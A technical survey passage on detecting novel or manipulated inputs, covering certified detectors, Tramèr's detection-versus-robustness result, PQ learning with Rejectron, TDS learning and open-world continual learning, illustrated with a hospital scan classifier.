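The second term adds the same amount to every class, so the predicted label never changes. If q has a proven upper limit of 0.3 under any allowed attack, then with ten classes the final confidence is at most 0.3 + 0.7/10 = 37%, however confident the classifier is. Clean accuracy and detection stay close to those of ordinary outlier exposure.

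But the proof only helps if the certified network recognises the input as novel. If q could be as high as 0.95, the limit on the final confidence is 95.5%, which would catch very few novel inputs. Both methods limit how familiar a novel input can look, but neither stops an attacker from making familiar inputs look novel. On CIFAR-10, their guarantees cover changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, about a third of 8/255.

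### Detecting tampering is about as hard as resisting it

Detecting and rejecting manipulated scans avoids less of the difficulty of robust classification than the hospital might hope. Suppose a system classifies an untouched scan correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the scan. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a classifier then exists that gives the correct label for every altered version within ε/2, without rejecting any.

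The proof constructs that classifier. Given an altered scan, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the original system accepts, and outputs the label the system gives that image. The search always succeeds, because the untouched scan is within ε/2 of the altered one and the system accepts it. Every image searched is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the untouched scan, so the system either rejects it or labels it correctly, which means the classifier's output is correct.

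The new classifier may be impossible to use, because it has to search an enormous number of images and the proof gives no efficient way to do this. A practical detector could therefore still exist where no practical robust classifier does. The result is more useful for checking published claims. If a detector achieves this kind of protection on 90% of ImageNet photographs with a limit of 8/255, then a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 must also exist, but the best one in Bunzel's comparison reached 62.12%. The detector might be a breakthrough, but more likely it was tested against a weak attack. Tramèr found that most of the published detectors he checked implied robust classifiers far better than any known at the time.

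The theorem concerns manipulated inputs from known classes. For new classes, a detector that must resist attacks in both directions is already a robust classifier with two labels, familiar and novel, so treating the task as detection does not make it easier.

### False alarms when novel inputs are rare

Even without an attacker, most alarms can be false. Suppose 1% of 10,000 scans are novel and the detector's FPR95 is 40%, meaning it accepts 40% of novel scans when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. It then flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar scans and 60 of the 100 novel ones. Only 60 of the 555 alarms, or about 11%, are correct.

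AUROC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how common novel inputs are. If a new disease spread until it accounted for 20% of the scans, the same detector would flag 1,200 novel scans and 400 familiar ones, and 75% of its alarms would be correct. Under the reversed definition of FPR95, "40%" means that the detector flags 40% of familiar scans when it catches 95% of novel ones. In that case, if 1% of scans are novel, it flags 95 of them along with 3,960 familiar ones, and only 2.3% of its alarms are correct.

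The hospital's policy assigns a cost of 0.2 to sending a scan to a radiologist and 1 to an ordinary error, so reviewing all 555 alarms costs 111. If the classifier would have mislabelled 5% of the 495 familiar scans, the reviews prevent about 25 ordinary errors. Catching the 60 novel scans must offset the remaining 86. The detector is therefore worth using only if missing a new disease costs at least 1.4 times as much as an ordinary error, which most hospitals would probably accept.

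If an attacker manipulates the scans so that 80 of the 100 novel ones get through instead of 40, the detector flags only 20 of them, along with the same 495 familiar scans. About 4% of its alarms are then correct, and reviewing them is worthwhile only if missing a new disease is at least 3.9 times as harmful as an ordinary error.

A second check can reduce the false alarms. Suppose it examines only flagged scans, clears 90% of the familiar ones and keeps 90% of the novel ones flagged. Without an attacker, about 50 familiar and 54 novel scans remain flagged, so just over half of the remaining alarms are correct. The second check should use different evidence, such as the patient's blood tests, because a change to the pixels that fools one image detector may also fool another.

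## Error guarantees for models that may abstain

Certified detectors limit the effect of small changes to an image. A hospital might want a guarantee that also covers new scanners, unfamiliar diseases and tampering of any size. Such guarantees exist for some models that may abstain, but they depend on conditions that a hospital may struggle to meet.

### Why a model that must always answer has no guarantee

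Suppose a classifier labels scans as normal or abnormal and gets one in a thousand wrong. An attacker who finds one of those errors can submit the same unaltered scan repeatedly, pushing the error rate on submitted scans towards 100%. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, point out that the same thing can happen without an attacker. When COVID-19 emerged, hospitals received many similar scans of a kind absent from earlier training data.

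The training data may also give no information about how to label the new inputs. Two rules could both fit every training scan but give opposite labels to every scan from a new source. Each label the model gives a new scan is wrong under one of the rules, so a model that labels all the new scans mislabels at least half of them under at least one rule. More labelled scans from the old source would not show which rule is right.

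### Why novelty detection needs assumptions

Abstaining on every novel input would solve the problem if a detector could recognise them all. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang (2022) studied whether a detector can learn to do this from familiar data alone. "Learnable" means that the detector's error approaches that of the best available detector as the training set grows, whichever permitted kind of novel input appears. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the results and proved that detection is not learnable if familiar and novel inputs may have any distributions.

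A small example shows why overlap between familiar and unknown observations is a problem. Suppose half of all familiar scans look like type A and half like type B. A test set has 100 familiar scans and 200 scans of a new disease, which always looks like the same type, either A or B. Rejecting that type would give only 50 errors, all on familiar scans. Rejecting the other type would give 250 errors, and rejecting everything would give 100. The training data are the same whichever type the disease looks like, so more training data would not help a detector choose the right one.

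Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be unlearnable even when the in-distribution and OOD data do not overlap, disproving an earlier conjecture. Gaps remain between training examples however many there are, and novel inputs may lie in those gaps.

Detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance τ separates familiar inputs from novel ones. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of known size, the builder can calculate in advance how many training examples the detector needs.

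That number can be very large. Suppose every measurement runs from 0 to 1, the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any one measurement, and τ is 0.1. Each example covers a range 0.2 wide in each measurement, so covering all possible inputs takes at least 5 examples with one measurement and about 10 million with ten. Garov and Chaudhuri also found that detection is learnable when the two groups do not overlap and either has a sufficiently smooth probability density. If novel inputs have a smooth density, for example, only a small share of them can fall in a very narrow gap.

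Fang and colleagues showed that, for detectors built from fully connected neural networks, detecting novel inputs that do not overlap with familiar ones is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but an image of CIFAR-10's size can take about 10^7398 forms, so finiteness alone is little help. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

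### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues set a different goal, which they call PQ learning. The model doesn't have to recognise every novel input, but it must rarely give a wrong answer. (Chow's rule has a similar aim, but it needs the true chance of error, which is unknown under shift.) P is the distribution of training inputs, and Q is the distribution of test inputs, which may be anything. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q. It then produces a classifier and a rule for when to abstain, such that, with high probability:

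rejection rate on P + error rate on Q ≤ ε

The error rate on Q is the number of test inputs the model accepts and misclassifies, divided by the number of all test inputs, including those it rejects. It can therefore be low even when a large share of the model's answers are wrong. If the model accepts only 10% of test inputs and its error rate on Q is 2%, a fifth of its answers are wrong.

The guarantee assumes that one fixed rule gives the correct label under both P and Q, and that this rule belongs to a known class of classifiers C. A new disease fits this assumption only if one of the existing labels applies to it. An infected lung has a correct label if the choices are "normal" and "abnormal", but not if they are "healthy", "benign nodule" and "cancer".

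The limit on rejections has to apply to P, because none is possible for an arbitrary Q. If the test scans have nothing in common with the training scans, the model may need to reject them all. But without some limit, a model that always abstained would meet the goal. The rejection rate on Q depends on how far Q is from P:

rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of inputs. The bound holds because we can produce an input from Q by drawing one from P and changing it with probability TV(P, Q). If the model rejects the result, either it would have rejected the original or the input was changed. With a rejection rate of 2% on P and a distance of 0.1, the model rejects at most 12% of test inputs. If P and Q have no inputs in common, the distance is 1 and the bound is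 useless.

Another bound is more informative when only part of Q is unfamiliar. For inputs that are at most three times as common under Q as under P, the rejection rate can rise at most threefold. If the model rejects 2% of inputs from P, rejected inputs of this kind make up at most 6% of the test set.

### Rejectron, step by step

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for test inputs on which the training data leave room for disagreement:

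1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples. Since the true rule belongs to C, some classifier in C fits all the examples, so h makes no training errors.
2. Search C for a rival classifier c with the highest score, where the score is: (share of test inputs that are still accepted and on which c and h disagree) − (n + 1) × (share of training inputs on which c and h disagree).
3. If the highest score is at most ε, stop. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.

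The finished system answers only when h and all the rivals agree. The factor n + 1 makes one disagreement on a training input outweigh any gain on the test inputs, so each rival fits the training data perfectly. The program can search for rivals by ordinary training, using a dataset with n + 1 copies of each training input under h's label and one copy of each accepted test input under the opposite of h's label.

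The paper illustrates the problem with an interval on a line. Suppose a scan is abnormal when one measurement lies between two unknown values. The training scans at 1, 2, 7 and 8 are normal, and those at 4 and 5 are abnormal. Everything from 4 to 5 must be abnormal, and everything up to 2 or from 7 upwards must be normal. The lower end of the interval could be anywhere between 2 and 4, and the upper end anywhere between 5 and 7, so a model can avoid errors by abstaining in those two gaps.

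Suppose training scans lie at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and all are normal. The abnormal interval could be in any gap between them, or beyond either end. A model without test inputs would have to reject every gap to be safe. But suppose the hospital also has 100 unlabelled test scans. Sixty of these lie between 6 and 7, and no other gap contains more than 5.

Rejectron might start with a classifier h that labels every scan normal. With ε set at 5%, the first rival classifier labels the scans between 6 and 7 abnormal. It disagrees with h on 60% of the test scans, so Rejectron rejects the scans in that gap. No other rival that fits the training scans disagrees with h on more than 5 test scans, so Rejectron stops. The true abnormal interval lies inside a single gap. The model makes no errors if that gap is the one between 6 and 7, and at most 5 otherwise.

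The same reasoning works for other classes. The true rule fits the training data, so it is one of the possible rivals. If h disagreed with the true rule on accepted inputs that made up more than a fraction ε of the test set, the search would find a rival with a score above ε and continue. When Rejectron stops, the accepted inputs that h mislabels therefore make up at most a fraction ε of the test set. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

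Rejectron rejects few inputs from P because it never rejects a training input. If a given region contains 1% of P, the chance that 1,000 training inputs all miss it is about 0.004%. Rejectron chooses its regions after seeing the data, so the proof has to allow for every region it could have chosen. That allowance grows with the number of rounds and the flexibility of the class C.

### How much data the guarantee needs

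The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2, because an interval can include or exclude each of two points independently but cannot include the outer two of three points without the middle one.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, Rejectron can have an error rate of ε on Q with a rejection rate of d/(nε) on P. The two are equal when:

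ε = √(d/n)

In ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, the error rate is about d/n. With d = 2 and n = 10,000, that is 0.0002, compared with 0.014 for PQ learning. Halving the error takes four times as much data in PQ learning, but only twice as much in ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some classes, no algorithm can improve on √(d/n) by more than constant and logarithmic factors. When an attacker chooses the test inputs, the learner needs about d/ε² labelled training examples and as many unlabelled test inputs, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

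The constants and logarithms weaken the guarantee considerably. For the same d and n, the full theorem guarantees only that, with 95% confidence, the rejection rate on P is at most 13% and the error rate on Q is at most 26%. With a million examples of each kind, these limits fall to 1.5% and 3.1%.

A related theorem covers an attacker who knows the classifier and replaces any number of test inputs with anything. With d = 2 and n = 10,000, errors make up at most 7.6% of the inputs in that batch. The unaltered inputs that Rejectron rejects also make up at most 7.6%, so an attacker cannot use strange scans to overload the radiologists with rejected unaltered ones.

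### Tests on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten letters. The training set had 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters, and each of the two test sets had 48,000 images, half of them ordinary. The other half were capital letters in the first test set. For the second, an attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 brightness steps out of 256.

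The experiments used a simplified form of URejectron, a relative of Rejectron that compares training and test inputs without using labels. URejectron can work with any separately trained classifier and any number of classes, but it may reject more inputs than necessary. The simplified version trained one model to tell training images from test images, then rejected images that looked too much like test images. In both tests, a suitable threshold gave a low rejection rate on ordinary letters and a low error rate on accepted images.

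SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain without seeing test inputs, had an error rate of only 0.81% on the capitals. Its reported error rate on the test with repeated errors was 76.78%. That figure seems too high, because half the images were ordinary letters, which SelectiveNet almost always classified correctly. The paper's rejection rates imply an error rate of about 48% among accepted images. Even so, the result shows the weakness of judging each image separately, since a method that never examines the whole batch cannot detect 3,000 copies of the same mistake.

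The experiment was an easy test for URejectron, because thousands of near-copies of eight images are simple to recognise as a group. The simplified version also lacks the full algorithm's guarantee. A simple model may be unable to separate a suspicious cluster of test inputs from the training data around it, so Rejectron searches for rival classifiers instead.

### Stopping partway through a task

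Some systems make a series of decisions, and one wrong action can lead to situations that the training data did not cover. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this case with a method called SeqRejectron. The learner sees an expert's situations and actions in the training environment, but only the expert's situations in the test environment. For example, a self-driving car might learn from a fleet that records steering in one city and from dashcam videos without steering data in another.

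SeqRejectron picks one policy that fits the expert's recorded actions and a small set of others that also fit. The system follows the chosen policy until one of the others would act differently, then stops. If Rejectron were applied separately at every step, the number of examples needed would grow with the square of the number of steps, a factor of 10,000 for a task with 100 steps. SeqRejectron avoids that factor by checking whole sequences.

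The guarantee covers only harm that occurs before the system stops. It is therefore more suitable for a car that can pull over safely than for one that stops halfway through overtaking.

### Accepting or refusing a whole test set

Rejectron's search for rivals can be extremely slow. Even for some very simple classes, finding the classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so a method that is fast in every case would imply that P = NP. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, look for faster algorithms by changing the task. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the learner either accepts the whole test set or refuses all of it. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

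- Soundness: if it accepts, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution.
- Completeness: if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

The algorithms assume that the training inputs follow a well-understood distribution, such as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) one, but assume nothing about the test inputs. One general method compares moments, which are averages of products of measurements:

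1. Calculate the moments of the test inputs, using products of up to k measurements.
2. Refuse the test set if any moment differs noticeably from its value for the training distribution.
3. Otherwise, fit a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and use its sign as the predicted label.

This works when every classifier in the class lies between two low-degree polynomials that are close together on the training data. The squared gap between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the training and test moments match, the polynomials stay close on the test data too. With 100 measurements and products of up to four of them, the learner has to check about 4.6 million averages.

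Moment matching and related methods work for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the measurements with a threshold, and for combinations of these, decision trees and some logical formulas. Other classes are much harder, such as monotone functions, whose label can only switch from negative to positive as measurements increase. Ordinary learning of monotone functions takes about 2^√d steps, where d is now the number of measurements, while TDS learning takes at least about 2^d. With 100 measurements, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about a thousand steps for ordinary learning and at least 10³⁰ for TDS learning.

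With moment matching, a learner can also refuse an entire test set because of a tiny shift. Suppose the average square of a measurement is normally 1, but one scan in a test set of 10,000 has a measurement of 1,000. The average square rises to about 101, and the learner refuses all 10,000 scans.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) replaces matching with an upper limit. The average square of any low-degree polynomial must not be much larger on the accepted test inputs than on the training inputs. If a polynomial exceeds this limit, the algorithm finds a threshold above which the polynomial's values are far more common in the test set than in the training set, removes the test inputs above it and checks again. In the example, it could remove the one extreme scan and label the other 9,999.

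This produced the first tolerant TDS learners, which accept test sets with a small amount of shift, and the first efficient PQ learners for several standard classes. "Efficient" here means that the running time does not grow exponentially with the number of measurements, d. For linear classifiers with perfect labels and Gaussian training data, the time grows roughly as d^log(1/ε). With imperfect labels, the exponent for PQ learning is about 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 when ε is 0.1, so the algorithm would take too long to run.

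### Two results from May 2026

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that PQ learning and TDS learning are equally hard, up to a reasonable amount of extra computation, when the learner can assume nothing about the training distribution. This holds even though only PQ learning requires a decision about every input. Earlier work had shown how to turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner, and they showed how to do the reverse.

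Their method first runs the TDS learner on all the data. If it accepts, its classifier can label everything. If it refuses, it has found some difference between the training and test inputs, and this gives a weak clue about which set any single input came from. The method uses such clues to split the inputs into regions and runs the TDS learner again within them. It continues until each region falls into one of three groups:

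- The TDS learner accepts the region, so the system uses its classifier there.
- Almost all the region's inputs come from the test set, so the system rejects them.
- Almost all the region's inputs come from the training set, so any label will do, because few test inputs land there.

The system rejects only regions that are at most ε times as likely under P as under Q. Together, these regions have probability at most ε under P, as PQ learning requires.

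The equivalence also means that hardness results for PQ learning apply to TDS learning. An efficient TDS learner for linear classifiers that made no assumptions about the training inputs would solve a long-standing open problem about learning logical formulas. Klivans, Patel and colleagues avoided this obstacle for linear classifiers by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set. In the hospital, this could mean asking radiologists to label artificial scans, which may not have a meaningful diagnosis.

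*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) makes PQ learning faster for training distributions of known form. Like the tolerant algorithms of 2024, its method removes test inputs that give some polynomial unusually large values. But it checks the inputs that the classifier labels positive separately from those it labels negative, so it can work with a weaker condition on the polynomials.

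They also explain why the accepted test inputs should not have to match the training data exactly. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, test inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels everything from 0 upwards positive. It then labels half the training inputs and all the test inputs positive. This difference is harmless because the training data cover every test input. The method therefore requires only that no average it checks is too many times larger on the accepted test inputs than on the training inputs.

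For one class of classifiers based on quadratic formulas, the running time now grows as a power of the number of measurements instead of exponentially. For logical formulas that join s conditions with "or", the exponent in the running time falls from about √s to about (log s)². With a million conditions and natural logarithms, the exponent falls from 1,000 to roughly 190, ignoring constants. Despite this large theoretical improvement, the algorithm would still be far too slow to run at that size.

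### When no classifier is perfect

Radiologists sometimes disagree, and even the best classifier in C may make mistakes. Such noise weakens the guarantees because Q may concentrate on inputs where the classifier is wrong. Suppose the system rejects inputs that are more than R times as common under Q as under P. These inputs make up at most 1/R of P, but errors on the accepted inputs can be up to R times as common as in training. If the classifier's training error is 1% and R is 10, the limits on rejections under P and errors under Q are both 10%. Raising R to 20 halves the limit on rejections and doubles the limit on errors.

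Some of this loss is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if the best classifier is wrong on a share r of the inputs under both P and Q, no algorithm can always keep both the rejection rate on P and the error rate on Q below √(r/8). With r = 2%, at least one of these rates may have to be 5% or more.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the tightest known upper limit for efficient PQ learning. If the rejection rate on P may be at most η, then:

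error rate on Q ≤ λ_test + (λ_train + best training error)/η + ε

Here λ_train and λ_test are the training and test error rates of the classifier in C for which their sum is smallest. If all three error rates in the formula are 1%, a rejection limit of 10% allows an error rate of 21% plus ε, and a limit of 20% allows 11% plus ε. The hospital can estimate the training error, but it cannot measure λ_test without labelled test scans.

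TDS learning has a similar problem. Its standard guarantee for noisy labels bounds the test error by λ_train + λ_test + best training error + ε. Without shift, the three error rates are equal, so if the best classifier in a class is wrong 5% of the time, the guarantee is 15% plus ε, compared with 5% plus ε for ordinary learning.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the best training error from this limit, lowering it to 10%. The method requires that, for every classifier f in C, the share of test inputs on which f and the learner's classifier h disagree is at most ε above f's training error. This condition involves no test labels. With some extra computation, a learner that can meet it can also achieve the ordinary 5% guarantee when there is no shift. But for linear classifiers and a broad family of algorithms, meeting the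 condition takes time that grows at least as fast as d to a power proportional to 1/ε.

### Applying the guarantees in a hospital

The most obvious obstacle is the size of modern networks. A large image network can easily have a VC dimension d of a million or more. With d at one million, the PQ theorem would need about 20 billion labelled scans, and as many unlabelled ones, to guarantee a rejection rate of at most 10% on P and an error rate of at most 20% on Q. The theorem also requires training that always finds the best possible classifier. The simplified URejectron can run on a network, but the hospital would have to rely on tests instead of the theorem.

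The correct label for a given scan must also stay the same. If doctors change the definition of an abnormal nodule, h and all its rivals may still agree on the old label, and Rejectron would then accept the scan. Detecting this kind of change requires newly labelled scans, which methods with guarantees based on feedback over time can use.

Rejectron also needs a batch of test scans before it can reject any, and an emergency department cannot wait for thousands of scans to arrive. The department could label each scan immediately and run Rejectron at the end of the day, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest for image moderation. That might reveal a new disease early enough to help later patients, but doctors would already have received any wrong diagnoses from that day.

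Even when the guarantee holds, the rejections may fall mainly on one group of people. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the training data and the rejection rate on P is 2%. The system could then reject every member of that group without violating the guarantee. If the same group makes up 30% of patients at another hospital, and nothing else differs, the total variation distance is 0.28. The limit on rejections there is 2% + 28% = 30%, so the system could again reject the whole group. The hospital should therefore measure rejection rates for each group separately. Where training data leave a group out, Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more representative data, even at greater expense, or in some cases not using machine learning.

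## Learning new classes from rejected inputs

Rejecting scans of an unfamiliar infection keeps the classifier from mislabelling them. But if the infection spreads, radiologists will have to read every case themselves until the classifier learns to recognise it. Open-world continual learning combines the two abilities this requires, adding classes in stages and detecting inputs that belong to none of the classes learned so far.

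### From a rejected scan to a new class

In the earlier example, the detector flagged 60 of 100 infected scans along with 495 familiar ones. The hospital could turn these rejections into a new class as follows:

1. Collect the 555 flagged scans.
2. Group scans with similar features. Suppose a clustering program finds one group of 70 scans, of which 50 show the infection and 20 show old scars, and another group of 80 healthy scans from patients with pacemakers. It leaves the other 405 ungrouped.
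3. Ask radiologists to check the groups. They name the infection, remove the 20 scarred lungs and return the pacemaker scans to the healthy class.
4. Train the network on the new class while protecting the old ones, for example by replay, which mixes stored examples of old classes into the new training data.
5. Reset the detector's threshold, because the infection now counts as familiar and the update has changed the scores of other scans too.

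Automatic class discovery can group rejected inputs, but it can't decide which groups should become classes. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, note that whether to label an animal as a dog or as a particular breed depends on the application. A hospital faces the same choice when two infections look different but need the same treatment. Kim and colleagues conclude that, without people, a system generally cannot obtain labels for new classes or verify that the inputs it flagged are novel. For example, they describe a chatbot that learned unfamiliar phrases during conversations by asking its users what the phrases meant.

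People also supply few labels. The hospital would have to train its network to recognise the infection from about 50 scans, whereas the experiments by Kim and colleagues had at least 500 training images per class. Both those experiments and the ones by Aljundi and colleagues started from correctly labelled new classes, so they tested the training step and the detector but not the whole loop.

### How detection errors become training errors

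If nobody checked the groups, the 80 pacemaker scans would become a spurious fourth class. The network might then give the next healthy patient with a pacemaker a 50% probability of being in this class and a 45% probability of being healthy. The label would be wrong, and the low confidence could set off another false alarm, which would add the scan to the spurious class at the next update.

The 40 infected scans that the detector missed cause the opposite problem. The classifier gave them old labels, such as "benign nodule". If the hospital reuses these labels for training, the network learns that the infection is a kind of benign nodule, and the detector then rates later cases as more familiar. *Exploring Open-world Continual Learning with Knowns-Unknowns Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a related failure with an imaginary robot that learns "dog" from golden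 retrievers and correctly treats a wolf as unknown. After further training on Labradors, it calls the wolf a dog. In the paper's experiments, a method that separated successive batches of classes more clearly still misclassified unknown images that lay among the examples of a known class.

The flagged scans are also a biased sample of the infection, since the detector catches the cases that look least like known diseases. A network trained only on these may keep missing cases that look more like those diseases. After each update, the hospital should run the new classifier on scans that the old one accepted, and ask radiologists to review any that it now labels as the infection.

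### Splitting a class probability into two parts

Kim and colleagues call each batch of classes that a network learns together a task. If no input can belong to two tasks, then:

P(class) = P(class, given its task) × P(task)

Suppose the hospital's three original classes form one task and two infections added later form another. For a scan of one infection, the network gives the correct infection a probability of 95% within its task, but gives that task a probability of only 60%. The class probability is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. The logarithmic losses add up:

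−ln 0.95 − ln 0.6 = 0.051 + 0.511 = 0.562

About nine-tenths of the loss comes from uncertainty about the task.

Choosing the task is a form of novelty detection, because a detector for one task can treat every other task's classes as novel. If D_k is the probability that detector k gives to an input belonging to its own task, the system can combine T detectors by setting:

P(task k) = D_k / (D_1 + … + D_T)

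With ten tasks, suppose the correct detector gives 95% and each of the others gives 5%. The correct task then has a probability of 0.95/(0.95 + 9 × 0.05), or 68%. With 20 tasks it drops to 50%, although every detector is as good as before. Kim and colleagues prove a general limit, in which δ_j is the log loss of detector j and k is the correct task:

task loss ≤ e^δ_k × [(1 − e^−δ_1) + … + (1 − e^−δ_T)]

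For the ten detectors above, the limit is 0.53 and the actual loss is 0.39.

Good detection and good classification within each task are therefore sufficient, because the total loss is small if both of their losses are small. They are also necessary. Log losses cannot be negative, so if the total is at most η, neither part can exceed η. Adding up the class probabilities within each task also gives a detector for that task with a loss of at most η. The necessity result therefore mostly describes what a good classifier already does, and it doesn't mean that the builder must add a separate detector.

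"Good" here means a low log loss, which is a stricter requirement than a high AUROC. Suppose detector A gives its own inputs a probability of 30% and all others at most 20%, while detector B gives its own inputs 90% and all others 80%. Both have an AUROC of 100%, but the system assigns A's inputs to B because 80% is more than 30%. The detectors' probabilities must be on the same scale as well as in the right order.

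Telling learned tasks apart also doesn't ensure that a system will notice a class it has never seen. For that, Kim and colleagues add an extra "unknown" task:

P(unknown) = N / (D_1 + … + D_T + N), where N = (1 − D_1) × … × (1 − D_T)

If three detectors each give an unfamiliar scan a probability of 10%, the probability that it is unknown is 71% (0.729/1.029). With 20 such detectors, it falls to 6%. Under this rule, a system that keeps adding tasks needs increasingly accurate detectors to continue recognising new diseases.

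### Putting the theory into practice

Kim and colleagues combined two existing ways of protecting earlier tasks with a strong detector:

- HAT learns which units of the network each task needs and blocks later changes to parameters that connect those units.
- SupSup leaves the network's initial parameters unchanged and learns which of them to switch on for each task.

Both methods almost eliminate forgetting within a task, but they were designed for systems that are given the task each input belongs to. Kim and colleagues removed that requirement by training the network on each task with CSI, a detection method that creates extra classes from copies of the images rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. These copies train the network on images that resemble its classes but don't belong to them. The system stores no images from earlier tasks. At test time, it averages its outputs over the four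 orientations and picks the highest-scoring class across all tasks.

The comparison covered 18 earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The table gives accuracy on all classes after the last task. BiC and DER++, two strong replay methods, stored 200 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for the other datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | Tiny-ImageNet, 5 tasks | Tiny-ImageNet, 10 tasks | Average |
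|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 62.7% | 41.1% | 25.6% | 38.5% | 29.8% | 39.5% |
| SupSup | 62.4% | 44.6% | 34.7% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 44.0% |
| BiC | 61.4% | 52.9% | 48.9% | 41.7% | 33.8% | 47.7% |
| DER++ | 66.0% | 53.7% | 46.6% | 35.8% | 30.5% | 46.5% |
| HAT + CSI | 87.8% | 63.3% | 54.6% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 59.7% |
| SupSup + CSI | 86.0% | 65.1% | 60.2% | 48.9% | 45.7% | 61.2% |

CSI improves classification within each task as well as detection, and both contribute to its gains. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, it raised HAT's accuracy within the correct task from 84.0% to 92.0%. When HAT had the right class within the correct task, it also chose that task 69% of the time with CSI, up from 49% without it (overall accuracy divided by accuracy within the task). Better task identification therefore explains most of the improvement. CSI's extra image variations could also explain the gains, but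 adding them to three of the best earlier methods made those methods worse.

Using a small store of old images to adjust each task's detector outputs to a common scale raised the average result for HAT with CSI a little further, from 59.7% to 62.1%.

MORE, another method from the same paper, starts from a network pretrained on 611 ImageNet classes, after Kim and colleagues removed 389 that resembled classes in the tests. MORE freezes this network and trains small added layers, which it protects with HAT. Each task has its own classifier with an extra "none of these" output. Stored images from other tasks serve as training examples for that output, whereas ordinary replay would use them to retrain the network on their old labels. MORE also multiplies each class probability by a factor that shrinks as the input's features get further from the task's training data.

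Across the same five experiments, MORE had an average accuracy of 71.59%, compared with 68.25% for the best of 13 earlier methods using the same pretrained network. Halving the number of stored images barely changed MORE's accuracy but lowered DER++'s by almost five points. MORE's advantage was less clear in detecting new classes, where its average AUROC for distinguishing learned classes from those of later tasks was 82.23%, only slightly above the best earlier method's 80.98%.

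### Detection gets worse as classes accumulate

Aljundi and colleagues compared novelty detection on old and recent classes as a network learned ten batches of small photographs. The network was told which batch each familiar image came from. Without protection against forgetting, scoring images by the network's highest class probability gave an AUROC of 80% for the newest classes but 64% for older ones. Two methods that limit forgetting raised the AUROC for older classes to 75% and 77%, but lowered it for the newest classes to 74% and 77%.

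Some rejected inputs will belong to classes the network has forgotten. In a sequence of eight very different datasets, a detector called ODIN, which slightly alters each image before measuring confidence, could separate forgotten images from unseen ones with an error of 1.3% to 4.2% late in the sequence. Forgotten and unseen images were hard to separate when all the classes came from one collection, as in the earlier test. A radiologist can easily tell a forgotten class from a new one. If many flagged scans show ordinary cancers, the hospital needs to restore an old class before adding a new one.

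*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 450 combinations of learning and detection methods on CIFAR-100. Simple scores based on the classifier's output, such as its highest probability or energy, were the most reliable. Mahalanobis distance usually did badly, probably because its stored class averages were out of date. It did much better with iCaRL, which stores examples and classifies by distance to each class's average, so the best learning method and the best detection method do not necessarily make the best combination.

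Even the reliable scores did much worse with ordinary replay than with full retraining. With ten stages, the highest-probability score had an AUROC of 74.5% when the network retrained on all earlier data at every stage, but only 64.8% with ordinary replay. Outlier exposure raised BiC's AUROC from 64.7% to 72.1% but lowered its accuracy, averaged over the stages, by six points. With iCaRL, it lowered both measures, and accuracy fell by almost 33 points. PixMix, which blends training images with fractal patterns, improved both measures for most of the learning methods.

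Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, found that systems that store no old images mistook older classes for novel ones more often than they did recent classes. Their remedy, TA-KAN, passes each feature through a set of bell-shaped functions before classification. It uses narrower functions for older classes, so an unfamiliar input has to match them more closely to score well. At a distance of 1 from its centre, a function with a width of 1 gives 61% of its peak response, while one with a width of 0.5 gives 14%. TA-KAN also multiplies the classifier's confidence by the input's similarity to the closest earlier task.

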